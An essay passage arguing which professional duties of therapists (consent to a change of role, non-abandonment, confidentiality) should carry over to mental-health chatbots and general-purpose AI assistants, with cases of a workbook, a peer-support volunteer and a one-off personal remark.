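The duty to get consent for a change of role deserves more attention than it gets. Under the American Counseling Association's code, a counsellor who moves from individual to family counselling, for example, must explain the change and the client's right to refuse it. A chatbot changes roles when it treats a question about bedtimes as an opening to discuss grief. Asking "Would you like to talk about that, or stay with sleep?" would be enough, provided the chatbot accepts the answer and the user hasn't already refused.

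Therapists' rules on ending care fit chatbots less well. The counselling code forbids abandoning clients and requires counsellors to help arrange continued treatment during holidays, during illness and after counselling ends. A chatbot's service can be interrupted for other reasons, such as when its company withdraws the app, closes an account or puts the next reply behind a paywall. Counsellors may stop seeing clients who don't pay as agreed, recommending someone else if necessary, so forbidding a company to end a free trial would be too strict. But the company should still warn users in time for them to save their conversations, and it shouldn't ask for payment in the middle of a crisis.

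A company also mustn't use a ban on abandonment as an excuse to keep messaging a user who has said goodbye. She ended the session herself, so the company doesn't owe her repeated check-ins.

Utah restricts the sale of what people tell chatbots, and the FTC acted against BetterHelp for breaking its privacy promises. Wright therefore went too far when she told Scientific American that chatbots have "absolutely no legal obligation" to protect this information. Her comparison with therapists is still useful, because therapists work under confidentiality laws and a professional code, even though a court can demand their records too. For chatbots, the American Psychological Association recommends that the most protective privacy settings apply by default.

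The association also recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship. But limiting all memory would also erase the notes that let a chatbot respect a user's boundaries in later sessions. It would be better to let users choose what the chatbot remembers. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees, who liked that ChatGPT remembered things, wanted this control.

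The code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) shows why some duties need a person to hold them. The version in force since January 2026 binds the association's members, and ignorance of a rule is no defence. If a member resigns during an ethics investigation, the committee still completes it. Members also remain accountable when they work for an organisation, and must take reasonable steps to resolve any conflict between its demands and the code. The code therefore binds a member who helps to design an app, but not her employer, so the company can use a prompt that presses people to stay even if she objects.

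### A book, a volunteer and a single confidence

A workbook on grief might ask, "What did you never get to tell your father?" and leave six blank lines. The question is very personal, but the reader can turn the page, and nobody collects the answer. The duty to heed a refusal doesn't apply, because a book can't receive one. The author still has to be honest about their qualifications.

Wright calls chatbots the next tool people have turned to for answers after self-help books and the internet. That fairly explains why people use them, but unlike a book, a chatbot also receives users' answers, may store them and can ask again. The duty to heed refusals therefore applies only to products that can receive a reply. An app that displays a fixed exercise and saves nothing is close to a book. If it saves users' answers, the company needs confidentiality rules even if the app never responds to them.

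A volunteer on a peer-support line has no licence, but he should still stop asking about the hospital when a caller tells him to. This counts against the idea that only professionals have such duties. Other duties have to be adapted to his role. He can go home at the end of his shift, but he should first help a distressed caller reach someone else. He keeps confidences under the rules of his service, and he shouldn't diagnose anyone.

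Unlike a chatbot, the volunteer can truthfully tell a caller "I lost my dad too", which may be the most helpful thing he says all evening. He also gains nothing if the caller stays on the line for another hour. In an article by Parshall, Mitch Prinstein, the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology, advises people to be careful with a product that tries hard to form a relationship with them while its maker profits from their conversations and data. A chatbot company therefore needs some trader's duties that the volunteer doesn't, such as rules against using a user's loneliness to sell an upgrade.

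The hardest case is a general-purpose assistant that someone confides in once. A man asking for help with a spreadsheet writes, "Sorry, I'm slow today. My wife moved out on Sunday." He hasn't asked for support, and the assistant has no continuing relationship with him. It can write "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" and fix the formula. Asking what went wrong in the marriage would be intrusive, and following up the next week would wrongly treat him as a client.

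The duties that transfer directly work well here because each depends on something the user writes. If he adds that he doesn't want to talk about his marriage, the assistant should drop the subject, but it can discuss it further if he asks how people get through the first month. Confidentiality applies from his first remark, since the company now holds a fact about his marriage that he mentioned only to explain a mistake. The rules on ending care don't apply.

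It is less clear whether one such remark should oblige the assistant's maker to commission independent audits. A small company whose spreadsheet tool receives a personal disclosure twice a year could reasonably argue that it shouldn't. The maker of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users can't, because people make such remarks to it all day, and a habit of prying would affect a great many people who never thought they were using a chatbot for therapy.
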